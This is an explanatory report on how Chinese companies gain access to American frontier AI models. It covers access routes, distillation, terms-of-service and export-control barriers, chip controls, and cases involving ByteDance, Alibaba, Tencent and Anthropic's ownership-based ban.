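# Chinese AI companies' access to American frontier models, and its part in the US-China AI competition

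## How does a company get to use an advanced AI model?

Companies in the United States and China compete to build general-purpose AI models, which are programs that answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks from instructions in ordinary language. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models, and in late 2026 the strongest are American. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, do not offer their models in mainland China. Chinese companies have still used American models in their products, in their engineering work and as a source of training data. How they do this depends first on how any customer gets access to a model and who can refuse that access.

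The models at the frontier change quickly. In April 2026 Helen Toner, who heads a security and technology research centre at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board, named Google's Gemini 3, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude 4.7 and xAI's Grok 4 as examples of frontier models (Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). By November their makers had replaced all four. Which models count as frontier also depends on how they are measured. Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks with a score, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) combines several into an index that gives equal weight to office work, coding, science and general questions. Claude Fable 5.2 led that index in mid-November. The site Arena ranks models by users' votes between anonymous answers, which measure preference and can differ from ability. In the last week of November,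 Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first on Arena and Fable 5.2 eighth, according to *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly round-up by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

### Five ways to use a model

Suppose a retailer's checkout program sometimes charges customers twice, and the retailer wants a model to find the fault.

An engineer could subscribe to a chat service and paste the code into a web page. The provider then sees the code, the payment details and the engineer's network address, though a VPN can disguise the address by routing traffic through another country. If the provider objects to the customer, it closes the account.

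The retailer could instead pay for an API, which lets its own software send requests to a model on the provider's computers. Providers charge by the token, a fragment of text a little shorter than a word on average. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million tokens sent and $40 per million returned. The provider sees each request and the key that identifies the paying customer, and it can cancel the key. But it does not necessarily know who the customer is acting for, so a firm in a permitted country can buy API access and pass on requests from people in a barred one. This kind of reseller is called a relay service, or "transfer station".

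A cloud company may resell the same model. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Fable 5.2 to their cloud customers. The cloud company then holds the retailer's account and knows who pays the bill, so the developer relies partly on the cloud company's checks. The contract between them determines what the developer sees. Either company can end the service.

With a coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, the model opens the retailer's files without the engineer pasting anything. It changes them, runs the program, reads the error messages and tries again, often over many steps. Everything it reads passes through the provider's computers, so the provider receives far more of the retailer's code than it would through a chat. If the account is cancelled during the work, the repair stops unfinished. An agent also costs more to use than a chat. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate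 its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) put the average cost of one task in coding tests at $15.47 for Fable 5.2 in Claude Code and $6.86 for Gemini 4 Neon in Google's equivalent.

Finally, the retailer could download a model's weights, or parameters, and run the model on its own machines. The weights are the numbers, fixed by training, that determine how the model responds. The model's developer would not see the checkout code and could not take the copy back. A model whose weights anyone can download is an open-weight model. Chinese developers usually call these models open-source. In AI, that term mostly means open weights, according to People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026).

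A company that downloads a model's weights still needs hardware that can run them. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its weights take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes after heavy compression. That is far more than a consumer graphics card can handle (IT之家, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*). A small retailer would probably rent the model from a hosting company, so an outsider, though not necessarily the developer, could again see and block its requests.

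Providers use this control selectively. Anthropic sells Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 but with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, mainly to organisations that pass a verification programme. OpenAI limits GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. For ordinary models, providers instead monitor for misuse, which Toner judges has had mixed success. She adds that tighter filters would also catch legitimate customers. Providers have reason to care about this because they depend on selling access.

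### Who makes the models

Five American developers are relevant to this report. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which former OpenAI executives founded in 2021, makes Claude. Google and Meta fund their models with revenue from their very large advertising businesses. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now appears in rankings as SpaceXAI. The November flagship models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have closed weights, so customers can use them only through a service that someone else runs.

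The Chinese developers fall into two groups. One is large platforms with revenue and data from other businesses: Alibaba (online retail and cloud computing), ByteDance (TikTok and its Chinese counterpart, Douyin), Tencent (the WeChat messaging app and games), Baidu (search), Ant (the Alipay payment service) and Xiaomi (phones and cars). ByteDance's Doubao models processed more than 180 trillion tokens a day in June 2026, and its cloud arm, Volcano Engine, handled 49.5% of the model traffic on China's public clouds in 2025, according to *两年增长1500倍，豆包大模型，最新发布* (2026), a report in the Chinese financial newspaper 证券时报.

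The other group consists of specialist laboratories whose main business is models: DeepSeek (which grew out of a hedge fund), Moonshot, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), MiniMax and StepFun. They have no shopping site or messaging app to fall back on, but they have produced several of the best-known Chinese models. In the Los Angeles Times' *China's AI blitz puts OpenAI and Anthropic in a 'death zone'* (2026), the Beijing analyst Poe Zhao argued that a run of summer releases from both groups pointed to "a repeatable system" rather than one exceptional company.

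A well-funded company can still trail the best laboratories. Zhu Wenjia, a manager of ByteDance's model team, said in December 2026 that a fairly large gap separated the company from the frontier laboratories, according to *字節跳動：陸本土AI晶片將為大規模訓練提供支撐*, a report from Taiwan's 聯合新聞網. The capability gap is how far Chinese models trail the best American ones, measured in months or benchmark points.

| Developer | Leading or most prominent model, late 2026 | Source |
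|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | TecAdmin |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | TecAdmin |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | Artificial Analysis |
| Meta | Muse Wonder | IT之家 |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | IT之家 |
| Alibaba | Qwen4-Max | TecAdmin |
| ByteDance | Doubao 2.1 Pro | 证券时报 |
| Tencent | Hy4 | IT之家 |
| Xiaomi | MiMo V2.6 Flash | IT之家 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Artificial Analysis |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | IT之家 |
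| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | Artificial Analysis |

Baidu's models go by the name Ernie, Ant's by Ling and StepFun's by Step, while MiniMax numbers its language models in an M series.

Not all Chinese models are open-weight. Tencent (2026) announced Hy4 on 4 November with a promise to publish the weights, and did so on 20 November, as TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026) reported. In the same month, Alibaba put Qwen4-Max on general sale through its cloud service but did not release the weights. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) noted that this was a break with the company's earlier flagships.

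### How developers train a model

Training a model takes data, know-how and computing power ("compute"), which comes mostly from specialised chips. Training happens in stages, and a rival's model is more useful in some than in others.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The developer feeds the model trillions of words of text, along with other data, and the model learns to predict what comes next. This gives the model most of its general knowledge and ability.

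Post-training covers the later stages of training, which shape how the model does particular tasks, such as following instructions or repairing code. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and the training process strengthens whatever led to a good result. Moonshot built Kimi K3.1 Pro by giving its earlier K3 more of this training across several hundred fields. The new model scored 5.1% above the average, compared with 0.9% for K3, on a ranking that infers quality from how users react during real tasks. Moonshot also altered some of the model's internal layers, mainly so that long documents would take less computation to process, so post-training may not account for the whole gain. Still, the case suggests how much a developer can improve a model without training a new one from scratch.

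Distillation means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger model (the teacher). The student may learn from the teacher's finished answers or from its reasoning traces, the step-by-step text a model produces before its final answer. In an older form of the technique, the student learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible answer. Google distils its large Gemini models into the small, cheap Flash versions, and academics distil commercial models in their research, mostly without complaint.

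The dispute is over distilling a company's model in violation of its terms of service, typically to build a competitor. The neutral term is unauthorised distillation; American developers also call it illicit distillation or a distillation attack. It differs from stealing a model's weights, which would give the thief the model itself, because a company that distils through an API gets only text that it must then use to train its own model. Toner says this can help a company speed up or skip parts of development, but that public information does not settle how large the benefit is.

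### Three kinds of barrier

A contract, American law or Chinese law may restrict a Chinese company that wants to use an American model. Different parties set these restrictions, and the penalties differ, but people often conflate them in public debate.

A provider's terms of service, its contract with the customer, commonly list the countries where it does business and forbid using outputs to train rival models. Anthropic has long excluded companies in China, and in September 2025 it also barred firms anywhere in the world that are more than half owned by companies from unsupported countries. It did so because some groups had kept their access through foreign subsidiaries, according to RTÉ's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*. OpenAI's products are also unavailable in China, though some people there reach ChatGPT and Claude through VPNs. Breaking these terms is a breach of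 contract but not necessarily a crime. A provider that detects a violation usually closes the account.

American export law can block a sale that the seller wants to make. The Commerce Department decides which goods and technologies need an export licence, and violators can be fined or imprisoned. The department also keeps the Entity List, which names organisations that may not receive controlled items without a licence. The Pentagon's Section 1260H list of Chinese military companies is much less restrictive, because being listed does not by itself prohibit ordinary trade.

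Chinese law mainly restricts AI services offered to the public. Since August 2023, China has imposed content rules on anyone who offers generative AI to people in the mainland, and services that could sway public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. A shopping app that used an unregistered American model to answer customers would be in trouble with Chinese regulators even if the American provider were willing to sell. The 2023 measures do not cover companies that use a model only internally, such as one whose engineers use a foreign coding agent, although China's rules on sending data abroad may still apply.

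A Chinese company that uses an open-weight model avoids much of this, because it doesn't need a foreign provider's continuing consent. It still needs chips to run the model, and US and Chinese rules on chips matter a good deal.

### Chip controls since October 2022

In October 2022 the Commerce Department barred sales to China of the processors best suited to training large models. A year later it extended the ban to the slower versions that Nvidia, the dominant maker, had designed to comply with the first limits. Nvidia then offered a weaker chip, the H20, which the US government blocked in April 2025 and cleared that summer. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to sales of the stronger H200, with a 25% cut for the US government. Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026) put that chip about 18 months behind Nvidia's best. In January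 2026 the department began reviewing applications case by case instead of presuming denial. The conditions included testing in the United States and a cap on shipments to China at half the volume that went to American customers, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). The US government approved about ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, for up to 75,000 chips each, but they held back after guidance from Beijing, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. China has been pressing its companies to use domestic processors. Several large internet companies later obtained about 10,000 H200s each, while some 600,000 waited in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales of the H200 and related chips to China for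 the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. On 17 November it said that it had stopped shipping them, and gave no reason. The US government still bars sales to China of Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips, as The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* noted, and on 16 November it issued an interim rule against Chinese companies' remote use of Nvidia chips in overseas data centres.

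## What have Chinese companies used American models for?

Chinese companies have used American models in four ways. They have built the models into products, so that someone using a Chinese company's app gets answers from GPT or Gemini. They have given them to their own engineers as tools. They have used them to score the answers of other models, usually ones the company is developing. They have also trained new models on the American models' outputs. A company that loses access immediately loses the product component or coding tool, but any model it has already trained on those outputs keeps working.

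ByteDance is the clearest example of all four uses, and most of the available figures are about it. Reporters have established that several other large companies buy American models, but not what they use them for.

### Components of products sold abroad

Chinese companies use American models mostly in products for customers outside China, because a public service inside China needs a model that regulators have registered. In December 2023, ByteDance spokesperson Jodi Seth told The Verge that the company used GPT in products and features for markets outside China and its own model for Doubao, its chatbot in China. The Verge's article survives in a copy, techyes' *ByteDance is secretly using OpenAI’s tech to build a competitor* (2023).

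ByteDance buys these models from Microsoft rather than from OpenAI. Microsoft resells them through its cloud service, Azure, and its partnership with OpenAI lets it set its own policy on Chinese customers. Microsoft does not run the models in data centres in China because it fears they would be stolen, so customers there use them over the internet from data centres in places such as Singapore. Bloomberg described the arrangement in June 2026 in a story that The Straits Times ran as *Microsoft makes big AI inroads in China by selling OpenAI models*.

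Holmes reported in *TikTok Spending Drove Microsoft’s Booming AI Business* that TikTok was paying nearly $20 million a month for OpenAI models in March 2024, citing someone who had seen internal financial documents. That was almost a quarter of the revenue of Microsoft's OpenAI service, according to the trade publication DCD. By June 2026 ByteDance as a whole was on track to spend more than $1 billion a year with Microsoft, people familiar with the business told Bloomberg. That is about four times TikTok's 2024 rate, but it covers the whole company and includes other AI and cloud services, so spending on OpenAI models has probably grown by less.

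In November 2026 ByteDance was in advanced talks with Microsoft to spend about $500 million more, mostly on OpenAI models, according to The Information's *Microsoft Nears $500 Million Deal to Sell AI to ByteDance, Irking OpenAI*. OpenAI had complained to Microsoft that Chinese companies were distilling its models. ChinaTechNews noted in *ByteDance nears $500m Azure deal for OpenAI models, The Information reports* (2026) that The Information did not report that ByteDance had done so.

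ByteDance did not answer Bloomberg's questions about how it uses what it buys. People familiar with the businesses of Microsoft's large Chinese customers said much of the spending supports expansion outside China. That fits ByteDance's account from 2023, but it leaves unclear which features run on GPT and how much of the money goes to them.

The models in Trae, ByteDance's coding program, are easier to identify because users choose among them by name. A Singapore subsidiary launched it on 20 January 2025 with free access to OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Pandaily's *ByteDance Launches Trae AI Coding Tool for Developers*. ByteDance's later edition of Trae for China instead used Doubao 1.5 Pro and let users switch to two DeepSeek models, according to The Standard's *ByteDance debuts AI software development tool in China*.

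Trae's overseas edition lost Claude in November 2025, two months after Anthropic barred companies under majority Chinese ownership. KrASIA's *ByteDance app drops Anthropic’s Claude models* (2025) linked the loss to that rule. Trae emailed users that the remaining models would give them the same high level of performance. GMT8 Press' *Byte and Tencent's AI programming tools have both removed the Claude model* (2025) listed GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 among those models. Trae had good reason to reassure users after losing a supplier, so the email is weak evidence about quality. It does show that Trae could lose one American supplier and stay on sale with a mixture of American and Chinese models.

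Tencent has also offered different models in China and abroad. In September 2025 its coding tool CodeBuddy offered DeepSeek in the Chinese version and models such as GPT and Gemini in the international one, according to GMT8 Press (2025). In the summer of 2026, however, Tencent put its own Hy3 model into the international edition of WorkBuddy, an assistant for research, documents and other office work, and let customers worldwide use it free until the end of August (TechNode).

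Harvey, an American company that sells AI software to lawyers, offers stronger evidence that a Chinese model can now be part of a demanding product. It used to build its software by customising closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Harvey had made its latest model, Harvey Tenet, by further training Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3. Harvey said that Tenet beat both the original K3 and American frontier models, including Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on complex legal tasks. The comparison is Harvey's own, covers one profession, and measures K3 after specialised training.

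Customers abroad may want more than performance, though. In July 2026, Anthropic had 43.5% of the business market and OpenAI had 39.7%, according to figures from the payments company Ramp cited by Fortune, and most new buyers were still choosing the established American laboratories. A Chinese company selling to those businesses may want to offer GPT or Claude even where its own model would be good enough.

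### Tools for the company's own engineers

A company can usually say which model it has built into a product for customers, but use by its staff is harder to trace. Despite Anthropic's ban, Ant gave employees corporate Claude accounts through its Singapore entity, and ByteDance let engineers expense personal subscriptions, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude*.

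ByteDance makes its own coding tool, Trae, and would have little reason to pay for Claude Code if Trae served its engineers equally well. Its scheme for reimbursing engineers' personal subscriptions looks more like support for daily work than like buying a few licences for market research, though people who build coding tools do need to know what competing products can do.

There are few figures on the share of engineers who rely on American tools. In a January 2026 press release, Tencent said that more than 12,000 of its engineers used CodeBuddy, its own coding assistant, and that the tool helped generate over half of the company's new code and cut average coding time by more than 40% (AAP's *Tencent Cloud at Davos*). CodeBuddy can run on several models, and the edition Tencent released for China in 2025 ran on DeepSeek, so these figures show how much Tencent's engineers rely on coding assistants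 in general, not on GPT or Claude specifically.

Alibaba banned its employees from using Claude Code in the summer of 2026, after reports that the program contained hidden code for spotting users in China, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code's complicated China problem*. A Chinese commentary translated in ChinAI's *Claude Code's Future in China?* predicted that every mainstream technology company in China would follow within days. It said employers had until then tolerated the tool or even paid for it, and listed replacements from Alibaba (Qoder), ByteDance (MarsCode), Tencent (CodeBuddy) and Baidu (Comate). The Next Web's *Beijing flagged Claude Code as a back door* reported that analysts also expected Chinese programmers to move to domestic tools faster as a result.

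Engineers can therefore keep working when a domestic model replaces an American one, but it is less certain that they can work as fast. Employees used Claude Code even when Qoder and its rivals were available, and the tolerance and reimbursement of that use suggest that many of them thought Claude Code was enough better to be worth some trouble.

### Judge and teacher: ByteDance in 2023

A company that develops its own models can also use an American model as a judge. The developer sends the judge a question, one or more candidate answers and a marking guide, and receives a grade or a preference. Over thousands of questions, the grades show whether the latest version has improved. The developer can also use the grades in reinforcement learning, to make its model more likely to produce answers that score well. Judging then becomes part of training, and the judge influences the new model even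 if none of the judge's own answers enter the training data.

In December 2023, The Verge reported on internal ByteDance documents about Project Seed, the programme that produced the model behind Doubao. The documents indicated that the team had relied on OpenAI's API in nearly every phase of development, including training and evaluation. Employees regularly reached the API's usage limit, and some discussed on the company's chat system how to "whitewash" the evidence. OpenAI's and Microsoft's terms both forbade using outputs to build a competing model.

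ByteDance admitted part of this, telling The Verge that it had used GPT-generated data for annotation early in the project and had removed that data around the middle of 2023. Annotation normally means labeling examples, such as marking which of two answers is better. The company told the South China Morning Post that a small group of engineers had used the API in an experimental model never meant for release, and that this had stopped in April. It said it still used OpenAI's models to a very limited extent in evaluation, "such as score benchmarking" (Jiang, in *TikTok owner ByteDance says use of OpenAI technology in compliance*).

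The accounts differ on the timing and extent of use. According to The Verge's documents, the order to stop using GPT text came a few months before December, around the time Doubao won regulatory approval, rather than in April. ByteDance's two statements are compatible if the experiment ended in April and cleaning up the data took until summer. But its description of the experiment as small is hard to reconcile with a team that repeatedly reached its usage limits, unless most of that usage was for evaluation. The usage volumes that would settle this are not public.

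"Score benchmarking" is also ambiguous. It could mean that GPT graded Doubao's answers, or that ByteDance ran GPT and its own model on the same tests and compared the results. The team had reason to make that comparison, because management had told it to match GPT-3.5 by the end of 2023 and GPT-4 by mid-2024. A person inside ByteDance told The Verge that the evaluation work also broke the rules, while ByteDance insisted that it complied. Who is right depends partly on whether testing a model counts as developing it.

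OpenAI suspended ByteDance's account the day the story appeared, though it called the company's use of its API minimal. ByteDance did most of its GPT work through Azure (TechNode, 2023), so the suspension left most of its access in place. TikTok's payments of nearly $20 million a month came three months later.

ByteDance has kept rival models' outputs out of its training data since 2023, according to a Chinese report that relies on anonymous insiders and is summarised in Pekingnology's *ByteDance’s Ban on Distilling Rival AI Models unrelated to U.S. regulatory concern*. The company also sampled its own models' outputs for resemblance to GPT's, partly to catch annotators who might have secretly used GPT. Researchers asked for an exception several times from 2025 onwards, and management refused each time. Anthropic has accused several other Chinese developers, but not ByteDance, of collecting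 Claude's outputs for training.

After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in 2026, the researchers proposed a compromise. They would learn only from open-weight models such as K3, which ByteDance could run on its own servers without a foreign account, and not from closed American models. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, rejected that too. The episode suggests that a Chinese model can now be a useful model to learn from, at least for a laboratory whose own language model is weaker. Moonshot would benefit less, because it already has K3 and would need to copy a stronger model to gain much.

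American models are probably easier to replace as judges, because recognising a good answer often takes less ability than producing one, and developers can check code by running tests. But a laboratory that wants to know how far it trails GPT-6.2 Astra on its own private tests has to obtain answers from that model.

### Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent in Singapore

The Financial Times reported on 10 July 2026 that OpenAI and Google were selling AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Both American companies confirmed the sales, according to The Next Web's *The Singapore side door*. All three parent companies were on the Pentagon's Section 1260H list, Tencent since 2025 and Alibaba and Baidu since June 2026 (Fortune, 2026). The sales were still lawful because the list does not forbid ordinary trade.

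OpenAI said it blocks direct use from mainland China but serves certain Chinese-owned companies in places where it can apply safeguards and watch for misuse. It believes nationality alone should not decide who gets access. Google said its services are available in Singapore and Hong Kong under terms that prohibit distillation, but conceded that sophisticated users can get around geographical limits (Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI and Google are supplying AI to Chinese groups*).

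OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had already suspended API access in June for users affiliated with Alibaba over suspected distillation, and had informed the US government. It disclosed this after the newspaper contacted it, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI and Google sell AI models to blacklisted China groups*. Alibaba and Tencent did not respond to the newspaper, and Baidu declined to comment.

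The confirmations show that the subsidiaries were customers, but not how much they spent or which of the four uses they intended. A Singapore contract could support engineers in Hangzhou or a chatbot for shoppers in Indonesia. Ant's staff used Claude through an intranet connected to the company's Singapore entity, which shows that the address on a contract is a poor guide to where the users are.

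Tencent is often mentioned as a user of American models, but little about its use is documented. Bloomberg called Tencent, Ant and the food-delivery company Meituan significant buyers of models through Azure, but it gave no sums for any of them and found it unclear how they or ByteDance use the models. Apart from the Singapore sales, the only specific facts about Tencent are that the international version of CodeBuddy offered GPT and Gemini in 2025 and that, according to GMT8 Press, a Tencent coding tool dropped Claude that November. For Baidu, the only evidence is the Singapore sales. These reports don't show that either company's own models come from the outputs of American ones.

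Microsoft's revenue from AI on Azure in China rose by 400% in the year to June 2024 and roughly tripled the following year, according to a transcript of an internal sales meeting that Bloomberg reviewed. China was Microsoft's fastest-growing sales territory for this business. But those figures cover all Azure AI products sold there, and Microsoft also offers models from other developers. China brought in only about 1.5% of Microsoft's total revenue in 2024.

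### Companies with and without their own models

A large platform can usually keep its products running after it loses an American supplier. When Trae lost Claude, it had other models to offer, and in China it already ran on Doubao. Ant told Bloomberg that it develops its own models and that its core products do not depend on anyone else's. Such companies buy American models where those are better or where foreign customers want them. ByteDance evidently still finds many such uses. Its Doubao models handle an enormous volume of traffic, yet in November 2026 it was negotiating to buy more from OpenAI's reseller.

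A start-up with no model of its own has to rent or download one, and it has fewer ways to rent than a large company does. In China, Microsoft sells AI models only to established companies, not to individual developers. A large company may also have a Singapore subsidiary with staff and a legal department, while a start-up of a few people may have only a founder's personal subscription.

Claude Code suddenly stopped working for the co-founder of a Beijing start-up that makes AI applications. Anthropic had just begun asking some customers for a photograph and government identification, though he did not know whether that was the cause. Over the weekend he switched to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, even though OpenAI also bars customers in China (The Information). He could therefore lose access to Codex too.

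Changing a personal coding tool is also easier than changing the model behind a product. A start-up whose product sends every customer's request to Claude has usually written and tested its instructions to suit that model. If it switches, it must check that the product still calls other software correctly, keeps to the right format and handles the tasks it handled before. A platform has engineers to do this and other income in the meantime.

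Open-weight models have reduced the start-up's disadvantage. A company can rent K3 from a hosting firm in China, or adapt it with specialised training, as Harvey did. Harvey's backers included OpenAI and large venture funds, and many start-ups could not afford such training. They would use K3 more or less as Moonshot released it, and how much losing Claude would hurt them depends on how much worse K3 is at their particular task.

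## Which American companies refuse Chinese customers, and do the refusals hold?

Anthropic refuses any customer that a Chinese company controls, wherever that customer is. OpenAI and Google decide mainly by location, and both sell to Chinese-owned firms in Singapore. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models to established companies in mainland China. A Chinese group barred by one American company can therefore be a customer of another. Several groups that Anthropic bars have kept using Claude.

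### OpenAI's block of July 2024

The earliest restrictions were lists of supported countries, and both OpenAI and Anthropic left mainland China off theirs. In March 2024, Anthropic required customers who bought Claude through Google's cloud to use it only in countries and regions Anthropic supported (Anthropic, 2024). These terms restricted where people used the model, regardless of who owned the customer.

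ChatGPT was not available in mainland China, but companies there could at first build applications on OpenAI's API, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Won’t Follow OpenAI in Blocking China’s Access to AI Models*. OpenAI had enforced its limits lightly until it blocked China, according to China's Securities Times, as cited in *OpenAI Blocks China and Elsewhere*.

On 24 June 2024, OpenAI emailed users that it would start blocking API traffic from unsupported places on 9 July. Its list of 188 supported countries and regions at the time left out mainland China, Hong Kong and Macao, Yicai Global reported. It also left out North Korea, Iran and Russia, according to Caixin Global's *OpenAI Enforces Harsher API Restrictions on Unsupported Countries* (2024). OpenAI was enforcing a policy it already had, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Taking Steps to Block China's Access to Its AI Tools* (2024). Chinese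 developers immediately began trying to win over the customers OpenAI was about to drop.

ChinaTalk's *OpenAI Pulls the Plug on China* expected the block to do the most harm to developers whose apps were little more than a new interface for ChatGPT, and to Chinese laboratories that trained their own models on OpenAI's outputs. It also took the block as a sign that the United States was extending export controls from hardware to software. That may have been right about the direction of policy, but in 2024 OpenAI was enforcing its own list of supported countries.

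Microsoft did not join OpenAI's block. A spokesperson said nothing had changed for its Azure OpenAI service and that eligible customers in China could still use models running in regions outside the country, according to OODA Loop. A large company that lost its OpenAI key could therefore buy the same models from Microsoft, but an individual developer in China could not, because Microsoft sells AI models there only to established companies. The block most affected the customers with the fewest alternatives, who were probably not the ones American officials worried about most.

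### Anthropic's majority-ownership rule

A company in Hangzhou can get around a country-based restriction by opening an office in Singapore and buying from there. Anthropic tried to prevent this on 4 September 2025 by adding a restriction based on ownership. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars any customer whose ownership puts it under "control from jurisdictions where our products are not permitted", wherever the customer operates. This includes any entity "more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions".

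The 50% figure is only one example of control. The rule's general wording could also cover a company in which a Chinese firm holds a 45% stake and can appoint most of the directors. But the majority test counts ownership by companies, so a start-up that a Chinese citizen founds in Singapore with personal savings is not obviously covered.

The threshold is harder to apply to indirect ownership. Suppose a Hangzhou parent owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 60% of a Singapore firm. Multiplying the two stakes gives the parent 36% of the firm, which is below the threshold, but the parent still controls the firm through the holding company. Anthropic did not specify in its announcement which way it would count, though the wording about control suggests that it would refuse the firm.

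One reason Anthropic gave was that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and a Chinese-owned firm abroad may find that pressure hard to resist. Anthropic also said such a firm might use Claude to build applications that end up serving the Chinese military, or distil Claude to improve its own models and compete globally with technology companies from the United States and allied countries. The concern about competition is commercial as well as strategic, since Anthropic is one of those companies.

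An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would reduce revenue by "the low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). The executive also expected to lose some business to competitors, The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea* reported. The estimate is Anthropic's own, but the company would have had little reason to adopt the rule if its only aim were to protect sales.

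Semafor called this the first time an American AI company had limited sales to China, but OpenAI had imposed a block a year earlier. Nicholas Cook, a lawyer who has worked on AI at international firms in China, told AFP more narrowly that it was the first formal, public prohibition of its kind by a major American AI company. He thought the immediate commercial effect might be modest because American providers already faced barriers in the Chinese market.

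The rule took effect immediately and covers both direct customers and those who use Claude through a cloud company. ByteDance's Trae lost access to Claude two months later.

### A Singapore subsidiary that is 60% Chinese-owned

Chinese companies have ordinary reasons to set up in Singapore. Fortune (2026) said it is often the first step abroad for firms such as Tencent and Alibaba, which offer AI researchers with doctorates $150,000 to $273,000 a year there. An executive who sells to Chinese companies told the magazine that some of his customers' researchers can't leave China without informing the government, so those companies need local staff abroad.

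A Hangzhou company owns 60% of a hypothetical software firm in Singapore, and Singaporean investors own the rest. The firm has 30 engineers in Singapore and 20 in Hangzhou, and it wants an American model to help all of them write code.

| Provider | 30 engineers in Singapore | 20 engineers in Hangzhou |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, directly or through a cloud | No, because of ownership | No, because of ownership and location |
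| OpenAI | Yes, if OpenAI accepts the firm | No, because of location |
| Google | Yes, but no distillation | Outside the markets Google has named |
| Microsoft, selling OpenAI's models | Yes, if eligible | Yes, if eligible, from data centres outside China |
| Meta, for Llama weights already downloaded | Yes, within the licence | Yes, within the licence |

According to *Supported countries and territories*, an account holder risks suspension for "accessing or offering access" to OpenAI's services outside the listed places. If the firm's Singapore office lets the Hangzhou engineers in through the company network, all 50 could lose the service. OpenAI also told the Financial Times, as translated by Il Sole 24 Ore, that it serves only "certain companies" of this kind, so a Singapore address does not entitle anyone to an account.

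A customer with one Azure contract may be allowed to use some of the models Microsoft sells but not others. The Hangzhou engineers could use GPT through Azure, although OpenAI would block them if they came to it directly. They could not use Claude through Azure, because Anthropic's ban also applies on resellers' platforms.

Meta's position is less clear. It published the weights of its Llama models, so a company that has downloaded them can run them in Hangzhou without further service from Meta. But publishing those weights doesn't show whether Meta would sell the same company access to its newer Muse models.

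If the Hangzhou parent cut its stake from 60% to 40%, only Anthropic might change its answer. The Free Press Journal reported that Anthropic describes itself as the only frontier AI company that restricts sales to Chinese-controlled companies, including subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. OpenAI's, Google's and Microsoft's policies are consistent with that claim. American rules can also block access that a provider would allow. In July 2026 they blocked direct access to a few of the newest models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Fable and Mythos, according to The Next Web.

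### What the Financial Times found in July 2026

On 3 July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Chinese companies had kept using Claude despite Anthropic's ban, through overseas subsidiaries, cloud resellers, personal subscriptions and relay services.

Anthropic wrote the majority-ownership rule to prevent arrangements like Ant's corporate accounts, which Ant held through its Singapore entity. The rule alone did not stop such use.

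ByteDance reimbursed engineers for personal subscriptions, so the engineers were the customers and the company's name stayed off the accounts. Five employees described the scheme, which began in 2026, and said that engineers connected through VPNs (OODA Loop). Anthropic's consumer terms limit personal accounts to the same supported regions, and Anthropic prohibits both access from China and "facilitating" it. It is arguable whether an employer facilitates access by reimbursing subscriptions, but ByteDance evidently knew which subscriptions it was reimbursing.

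Other companies went through a cloud reseller. Microsoft sold API access to Singapore entities of Chinese groups, and engineers on the mainland then used Claude over their companies' internal networks, according to 최's Korean account of the investigation, *中 앤트, 클로드 몰래 쓰다 딱 걸렸다*. Microsoft replied that Anthropic monitors use of its service and enforces its terms, with Microsoft's support. Anthropic said it works with partners to find and ban violators. The statements are compatible, but they leave unclear which company should have checked who owned a new Azure customer. Microsoft holds the contract and knows the customer's name, while Anthropic wrote the rule and had the stronger reason to apply it.

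None of this broke American or Chinese law, the newspaper found. It broke Anthropic's terms of service.

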